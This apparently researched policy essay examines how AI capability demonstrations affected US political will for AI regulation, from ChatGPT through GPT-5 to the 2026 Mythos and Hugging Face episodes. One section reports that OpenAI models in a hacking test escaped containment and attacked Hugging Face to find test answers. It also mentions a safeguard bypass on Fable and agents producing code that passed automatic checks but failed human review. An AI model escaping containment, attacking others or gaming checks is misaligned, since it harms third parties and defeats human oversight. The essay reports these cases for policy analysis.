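| What drove your vote (Cygnal, after the election) | AI: 1%, the lowest of any option |
| Were AI data centres a factor in your vote (NBC exit poll) | Crucial or major: 56% |

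The exit poll, whose 56% figure appears in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), let voters call any number of issues major, while the other two polls made them choose. The Cygnal result comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), which quotes the firm's founder, a Republican pollster, from a discussion a week after the election. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

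Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that 3% is not trivial, since practically nobody would have named data centres in 2024. It adds that voters worry about data centres mainly because of electricity prices, so polls would record some of the anger as concern about the cost of living. This is a fair point about data centres, but it makes AI itself look less important, because people angry about their electric bills would be just as angry if the building were a steelworks.

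The broader evidence suggests that AI decided few votes. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, and about four in ten said they were voting to oppose President Trump. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

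Voters sided against data-centre development in 40 of those 41 local contests. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had also run on hard-line positions against data centres.

Other results are harder to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "boosters". But Republicans in close seats would have lost in a wave against their party whatever they thought of AI. Reason reports that Democrats whose ads featured data centres tended to do worse than those whose ads didn't, possibly because their opponents had also turned against data centres.

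Campaign spending is no clearer a measure of public support. The industry's biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans its groups backed, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates.) But by Gage's count, groups that favoured AI safety or campaigned against the industry outspent the industry's groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

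AI can still affect political will without deciding an election, because officials respond to what they think might hurt them next time. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after its defeats. He predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though the president would still have to sign it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written to advise corporate clients, the law firm WilmerHale calls AI "a newly prominent issue" and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, with questions that include how companies test models before release.

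WilmerHale's account of the campaign itself does not mention testing. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. If frontier safety rules follow, it will be because legislators responded to general unease about AI with a kind of law that few voters had asked for.

### Jobs, bills, children and campaign money

These campaign themes are also rival explanations for the rise in salience, and they compete with both Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

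Pew's repeated question shows that fear for jobs is widespread and growing. In Verasight's survey, 78% agreed that AI would increase unemployment. Navigator found that 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the economy were anxious about AI, compared with 29% of those who were confident. But job fears rose over two years, so they don't explain why salience climbed so fast between August and October. Menon and Zhang's experiment also gives some reason for doubt, because forecasts of job loss made people worry more without changing the policies they wanted.

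Anger about electricity bills started earlier. According to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 by linking high bills to data centres and saying they should "pay their fair share". Annenberg's surveys suggest that this anger doesn't necessarily lead to support for AI rules. Between March and July, opposition to local data centres rose almost five times as much as the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

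Worry about children is common too. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% expected AI to harm children's safety online, more than expected it to harm jobs. But this probably isn't the main source of anxiety about AI, because parents would then be more anxious than other adults. Navigator found that mothers were about as likely as women in general to be more anxious than hopeful (46% and 45%), and fathers were slightly less likely than men in general (29% and 34%). Parents may still rank the issue higher, but these figures don't measure that.

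Campaign advertising fits the timing best. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governor's races in which Democrats' advertising attacked the technology industry or AI, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two Democratic ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and has an interest in a high count, but even half as many races would be a large increase. The ads don't fully explain the rise. Campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so voters must already have responded well to the subject before the ads reminded them of it.

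Most members of Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack, although its timing also fits. Unless the news spread widely in September, the attack can't have been on many people's minds when they chose their five priorities. In Navigator's October poll, the most common worry about AI was safety and security, which 44% put in their top two. That category combined threats to humanity with cyberattacks and ordinary scams, so it's impossible to tell how many had frontier models in mind.

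Most of these complaints involve distrust of technology companies. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 71% of Americans don't trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interests when they develop data centres, compared with 59% who say that of the national government. The distrust hypothesis would attribute this to people's experience of unreliable AI. But the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, whom Mills quotes, traced it to a longstanding distrust of technology companies, particularly social media platforms. People who already distrust these companies can want them regulated without having seen a chatbot make a mistake.

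Polls in early 2027 should help separate these causes, because the election advertising has stopped. If the share of respondents who put AI among their top five issues drops back towards 11%, the campaign probably produced most of the autumn's rise. If it stays near 21%, job fears or the incidents become more likely explanations, though congressional hearings on AI over the winter could be enough to keep the share high.

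## What governments did between ChatGPT and the GPT-5 launch

Governments' approach to AI changed much more between 2023 and 2025 than public opinion did. Pew found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in each of those years. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes, then dropped "safety" from the institutes' names.

### A chatbot as the demonstration

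The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, did not make AI a central topic at its summits in 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT's release (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). In 2023, its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The code covered tests for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves.

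ChatGPT was both a product and a demonstration of what AI could do. A minister could type in a question and be surprised by the answer without needing a briefing. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, had more effect on specialists. Obsolete argues that its predecessor was useful mainly as a proof of concept, whereas companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products.

Soon after GPT-4 came out, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began publicly warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the call for a six-month pause. In May, hundreds of researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman suggested licensing and testing to the Senate that same month.

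Governments responded within the year:

- The UK announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.
- In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.
- In November, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the US, China and other countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
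- The US launched its own safety institute the same month.

The government response to ChatGPT is the best historical evidence that a capability demonstration can raise political will. Experts issued warnings at almost the same time, however, so it is unclear how much of the response was due to the products themselves. The response also placed little burden on companies. Most of the new commitments were voluntary, and although both houses of Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, neither passed a frontier safety law.

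In France, the same products seem to have made the government less willing to regulate. Kraus recounts that France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and favored self-regulation by companies. By then, the French AI startup Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, had warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company. French officials thought AI was valuable enough that France needed a company of its own, and had not concluded that the technology was weak.

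California came closest to a strict law. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The votes were 48 to 16 in one house and 30 to 9 in the other, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model earlier that month, so the veto came when AI was visibly improving.

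### The retreat of early 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It was weaker than the best American models, but much better than most people expected from China. Nvidia's shares suffered record losses, and an influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that helped start the space race.

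DeepSeek's R1 made people think AI was more advanced than they had realised, which should have increased support for safety rules if that impression were enough. But many in Washington worried about China getting ahead, and rules that slow American companies look like a mistake to someone with that worry. The previous autumn, before R1, a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards AI smarter than humans. R1 gave people who already thought this way a vivid example, and its separate effect on policy is hard to measure.

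At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the US and UK refused to sign the closing statement. France, the host, had started planning a summit about economic opportunity well before Trump's election. Later that year the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US replaced "Safety" in its own institute's name with "Standards and Innovation". In June, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that didn't contain the word "safety".

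Kraus attributes the retreat to the Trump administration's influence, international competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. By then, OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, and Ukraine was using AI-assisted drones against Russian aircraft. These causes don't depend on officials thinking AI is weak, and they fit better with the British experiment in which people who found ChatGPT useful became less supportive of limits on AI.

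The retreat from regulation also had limits. In the first half of 2025, Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #123*, the plan failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a compromise, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill. Three weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which had a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation".

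All of this happened before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Congress had little political will left by then, so a disappointing model could not have reduced it by much. The day after the launch, Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported a survey of leading lobbyists in which only 22% expected Congress to pass a federal AI framework that year.

### What people expected from GPT-5 and what they got

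The GPT-5 launch is the real case that best fits the complacency hypothesis, because hundreds of millions of people used the product, many were disappointed, and White House officials drew conclusions about AI as a whole. The fit isn't exact, because GPT-5 was one of the best models available and was weak only compared with what people expected.

OpenAI had raised those expectations. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, as Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Before the launch, he said GPT-5 had scared him and compared using it to having a PhD-level adviser on any topic. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, writes that many people had hoped GPT-5 would be a leap like GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been.

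Instead, GPT-5 performed about as well as OpenAI's existing o3 model on several programming tests and well below xAI's Grok 4 on a test of puzzles that are easy for humans. The launch also went badly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. ChatGPT's new router, which was supposed to send each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer, was broken. Users couldn't easily tell which model had answered them, so some probably judged GPT-5 by its weaker model. OpenAI had also removed its older models without warning. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, whose personality they preferred, and OpenAI restored it within days.

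The *Financial Times* soon asked "Is AI hitting a wall?", and *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown. According to Obsolete, the *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on AI's uses than on abstract ideas like AGI. The article left out his next point, that AI was still progressing very rapidly and that today's systems were very limited compared with what was coming. The newspaper added it after he complained.

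### Whether GPT-5 was on trend

METR's test results differed from the headlines. It estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes, a record at the time. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the model "somewhat above-trend".

Figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) allow a rough check. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every 196 days.

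1. METR's original estimate for o3, which came out 113 days before GPT-5, was 94 minutes.
2. At the long-term rate, a new model should have reached 94 × 2^(113/196), or about 140 minutes.
3. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes.

So GPT-5 was almost exactly on the long-term trend. But progress had been faster since the start of 2024, with a doubling time of about 109 days on the same set of tasks. At that rate, GPT-5 should have reached 193 minutes. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the predictions from both trends. The tests gave no good reason to think AI had stopped improving, but they couldn't rule out some slowing from the pace of the previous year and a half.

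GPT-5 was also a much bigger advance on GPT-4 than it seemed. By the estimates Obsolete used, GPT-5 could handle tasks 27 times as long as GPT-4 could, compared with a 33-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People noticed the earlier leap because there had been little to try in between. By August 2025, they had used several intermediate models, and they compared GPT-5 with rivals that were a few weeks old.

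### What Sacks and Krishnan concluded

Two days after the GPT-5 launch, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that Sacks also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks's argument was only partly about AI being weak. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted his full post, which doesn't mention GPT-5 by name and praises the "strong improvement" in recent models. His main evidence was that competing companies' models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He thought this could not happen if one model had begun to improve itself rapidly and pull ahead of the others. He also argued that AI still needed people to set its goals and check its work, which is closer to the complacency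 hypothesis, but he acknowledged that the situation could change.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post and agreed with Sacks, but he was "quite pleased" with GPT-5. So a person could dismiss the more extreme predictions about AI without being disappointed by the product.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, relied more directly on the disappointment. He wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Whether that was reasonable depends on what he meant by imminent. GPT-5 was fair evidence that OpenAI wouldn't build AGI within a few months, but much weaker evidence about the next five years, which matter more for a law that takes two years to pass and put into effect.

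Neither Sacks nor Krishnan supported strict rules before GPT-5 launched. Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan* describes Krishnan as "a key architect" of the AI Action Plan, which came out 15 days before GPT-5. Sacks had described the AI race as a contest for market share for months before the launch. These dates support Mowshowitz's view that GPT-5 gave officials a new talking point for a course they had already chosen.

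The launch did affect how people in Washington talked. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, said it was fascinating how widely people there were already discussing what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Talk like this could have influenced undecided officials, but the effect would be hard to detect because officials seldom say publicly that they have lost interest in a bill.

### Did the launch change federal policy?

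Obsolete suggests that the GPT-5 launch may have influenced US chip export policy, noting that soon after Sacks's post, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. But the 8 August issue of Transformer reported that a backlog of licence applications was already delaying H20 shipments, so the government must have been prepared to allow the sales before the launch. After the launch, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

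The *Financial Times* quoted a think-tank researcher who thought American efforts to help other countries adopt American AI probably reflected a lower expectation of sudden AGI. The Action Plan had made exporting American AI a goal in July, before GPT-5 launched, so the launch can't have started that policy either.

The administration's opposition to state AI laws also began before the GPT-5 launch. A week after the launch, Transformer quoted an interview in which Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, recalled that the president's speech announcing the Action Plan had included a call for federal rules to override state ones. On 11 December, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).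 The order also threatened some federal funding for states but exempted child-safety laws. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws.

The administration was therefore using an executive order to pursue the same aim that the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 before GPT-5 launched. The launch may have made the order easier to defend, but the order can be explained without it.

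### The laws that California and New York passed

After GPT-5 launched, two of the largest states enacted their frontier safety bills. State politicians would probably have dropped these bills if GPT-5 had persuaded them that frontier models were harmless.

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than eight weeks after the GPT-5 launch and exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) says that companies and members of the public can report safety incidents to the state's emergency office.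 The law also protects whistleblowers.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators weaken it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The table uses the comparison in Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

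| | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

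Of the frontier safety rules in this table, only incident reporting survived in both states. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns".

This leaves a weaker version of the complacency hypothesis, in which GPT-5 didn't stop the laws but made it easier to remove their strictest parts. The timing in New York fits, since the legislature passed a strict bill before the launch and Hochul weakened it afterwards. But the reasons on record have nothing to do with AI being less capable than people thought. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI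 safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists argued for uniform state rules.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul first proposed replacing New York's entire bill with California's text, and legislators then negotiated some tougher provisions back in. California's law therefore served as a precedent for regulating frontier models, but also as a reason to regulate them less strictly than New York's legislators had wanted.

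In California, Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year before GPT-5. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he credited an expert report on frontier AI that he had commissioned after the veto, and pointed to the lack of federal standards. Industry groups were lobbying him in August, but the only argument Transformer described in any detail was about duplicate rules. OpenAI suggested that California treat it as complying with state law because it had signed agreements such as the EU's code of practice.

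GPT-5's disappointing launch probably made little difference to what Hochul signed, because the same kinds of objection had defeated SB 1047 before GPT-5 came out. But we can't know what she would have signed if GPT-5 had astonished people. Politicians' stated reasons aren't always their real ones, and a feeling that AI had slowed down could have made lobbyists more persuasive.

### Whether lower expectations were reasonable

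Sceptics in August 2025 had better evidence than GPT-5's botched launch. Newport argued that training larger models on more text had made GPT-3 and GPT-4 much better, but was now giving smaller returns. Companies had turned to refining models after their initial training, which improved them on particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to tuning a car instead of building a faster one. Gary Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find 2025's models much more useful than 2024's, despite better test scores.

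METR itself had published results that supported this caution. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, though they thought the tools made them faster. In a separate test on some of the same tasks, an AI agent often wrote code that passed every automatic check but very rarely passed a human review. These results gave readers in August 2025 good reason to suspect that rising scores overstated AI's practical value.

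The reply to Newport's argument was that GPT-5, which OpenAI designed to be cheap and widely available, couldn't show whether a much larger model would have been disappointing too. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much computing power in initial training as the one before, but that the step to GPT-5 had not.

It was therefore reasonable to think AGI was less likely to arrive within a year or two, but the question wasn't settled. There was still a case for safety rules even with lower expectations. Marcus, one of GPT-5's harshest critics, put AGI roughly eight to 15 years away, which would give legislators time to prepare but little reason to ignore the possibility.

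Later models showed that progress had not stalled. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon to 214 minutes, about 55% higher than at the launch. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months after GPT-5, at 320 minutes. In May, it added a preview of Mythos to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its tests were unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. METR also reported no evidence that the exponential growth was slowing.

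The White House asked Congress to override state laws in March 2026, two months after METR published the higher estimates. Those results should have weakened any policy that depended on GPT-5 being a disappointment, so White House policy probably did not depend on it.

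## What governments did after the demonstrations of 2026

In 2026, two events showed officials that AI could do more than many of them had thought. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a test. If capability demonstrations raise political will, what governments did next should reflect that.

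### Mythos, from April to July

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March aimed to leave American companies largely free of regulation so that they could stay ahead of Chinese ones, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos and gave it only to selected companies, such as Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, so that they could strengthen their defences. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April, administration officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

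Over the following weeks, officials discussed a formal government review of new models before release, an idea the administration had abandoned in January 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. (The column discloses that its author is engaged to an Anthropic employee.) Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former safety institute, would carry out the reviews. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

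Very few of the people involved had used Mythos. The National Security Agency was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, but the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency still had no access in April. Most officials must have relied on meetings, briefings and Anthropic's account. Consumer products played no part in this, so whatever officials thought of free chatbots didn't stop them from taking Mythos seriously.

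The alarm didn't lead to a strict rule. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. PBS reported that he disliked the text and didn't want anything to hinder America's lead over China. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the delay reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, who had by then left his job as the White House's AI adviser.

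Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order mainly requires agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order also rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

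Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. That draft was also voluntary (The Washington Times, 2026), so the change shortened a request that companies could already have refused. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). The administration was redoing only part of it, because President Biden's order had been mandatory.

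On 12 June, ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration used export controls to ban anyone who wasn't a US national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. On 26 June, Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to a small group of American companies and agencies. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

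The government acted because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, according to *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). It relented once Anthropic had strengthened them. Around the same time, OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, then released it widely on 9 July after talks about its safeguards.

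### Hugging Face, from July to December

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack began at almost exactly the time of the model's public release. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards lowered, inside a closed environment. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to their test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the escape to around 9 July and the attack to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, and disclosed its part on 21 July.

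The government's talks with OpenAI had been about what outsiders could do with the model after its release. The talks didn't help prevent this incident, which happened inside the company during a test and also involved a stronger, unreleased model.

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. It would cover models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train, at companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. The maximum fine would be $20 million a day, 20 times the maximum penalty under California's SB 53.

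Six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill requiring independent security audits, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) adds that, before OpenAI's disclosure, Warner had already proposed mandatory testing by the NSA. The Kill Switch Act probably also took more than a day to draft. The incident seems to have drawn attention to ideas legislators were already working on more than it gave them new ones.

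The Republican chair and senior Democrat of a congressional cybersecurity subcommittee also asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time.

They had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation partly because the state laws on frontier models didn't cover the incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California requires developers to report critical incidents only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in New York and Illinois too.

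In September, after more incidents and warnings from whistleblowers, the Senate came closer to acting. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. One of the negotiators was Amy Klobuchar, who in 2023 had told Altman about ChatGPT's fake polling place.

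President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed new restrictions. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate talks were at a standstill by 29 September.

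That day, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

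On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created a board to set enforceable standards, given it access to frontier models at least 45 days before release, and required companies to report incidents. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner needed unanimous consent and that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board too much authority. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws.

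The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the White House agreed on several:

| Deadline | What each company has pledged |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team |
| End of December 2026 | Bring in an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that these controls must meet |
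| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

### Which measures bind anyone

Of the main federal measures, only the export directive legally restricted an AI company, and it lasted 18 days.

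| Measure | Date in 2026 | Does it bind AI companies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order on testing before release | 2 June | No, it binds federal agencies |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 12 June | Yes, until 30 June |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 | June | No, OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Bills on shutdown powers and audits | July | No, they are not law |
| White House accord | 29 September | No |
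| Deadlines for safety teams and auditors | 3 December | No |

A voluntary measure can still change what companies do. OpenAI delayed a product at the government's request, having just seen what happened to Anthropic. Companies may also keep a promise made publicly beside the president because breaking it would be embarrassing. But a company under commercial pressure can abandon a pledge more easily than it can ignore a law, and outsiders may not find out.

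In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked Trump to publish the framework that agencies had written under the June order for testing models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Without the text, voters can't tell what companies have agreed to or whether they are doing it.

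The export directive is the strongest evidence of political will, if political will means making sacrifices. It took a popular product away from all its users and cut off allies who were preparing their defences. The June order and the September accord required much less of both the government and the companies.

### Were these focusing events?

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory of focusing events to explain why some disasters make governments pay attention to a problem and others don't. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group of people. The public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time.

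This last condition matters because people who benefit from current policy would rather keep a problem quiet or define it themselves. When everyone learns about an oil spill on the same morning, the oil company and friendly officials have no time to do either. Groups that already wanted stricter rules can then point to the spill as proof they were right.

| Condition | Mythos | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
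| Sudden and rare | Yes | Yes, the first known attack of its kind |
| Harmful, or a sign of worse to come | Possible harm only | Limited actual harm, and a sign of worse |
| Harm concentrated on a place or group | Partly: banks and critical infrastructure | Yes: one company and its users |
| Public and officials learn together | Partly | Mostly |

Mythos didn't fit the last condition well. Anyone could read Anthropic's announcement, but ordinary people couldn't try the model, and much of what alarmed officials probably came from private meetings or classified work. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face reached the public and most of Congress on the same day, though Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Engagious's focus groups showed that many people still missed the news.

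The theory predicts a stronger response to Hugging Face than to Mythos. The legislative response fits, since members of Congress announced bills within two days of Hugging Face, but the executive branch acted more forcefully after Mythos. One possible explanation is that a president can act on a private briefing using existing powers, such as export controls, while a legislator has to persuade colleagues and voters, which is much easier when they have all heard the same story.

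It's also too early to conclude that Hugging Face failed as a focusing event. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in March 1989, Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act. Less than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and a new Congress takes office in January.

Several smaller shocks together might also have more effect than any one alone. Kahn and Forlini quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, who doubted that the Hugging Face incident would lead to regulation by itself. He thought it mattered more because it came only a few months after Mythos.

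### Other explanations for the response

The best evidence that Mythos changed policy is the timing. The White House showed little interest in regulation in the framework it published 18 days before the announcement, and senior financial officials held an emergency meeting three days after it. Rivalry with China and voters' dislike of data centres hadn't changed much in those three weeks. Slower causes may have affected what the White House eventually signed, but they don't explain why it changed direction in April.

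**National security** concerns were part of how the demonstration worked, more than a rival explanation for the response. Officials reacted to the model's hacking ability, which threatened systems they were responsible for. The June order is mostly about cybersecurity, and the June export controls restricted foreigners. A model equally good at something harmless might have got no response. National security concerns also limited the response, since Trump cancelled the May signing because he feared losing ground to China. DeepSeek's R1 had earlier made officials in Washington keener to race. An impressive model seems to increase support for controls when officials think about the harm it could do to them, but to reduce support when they think about a competitor getting there first.

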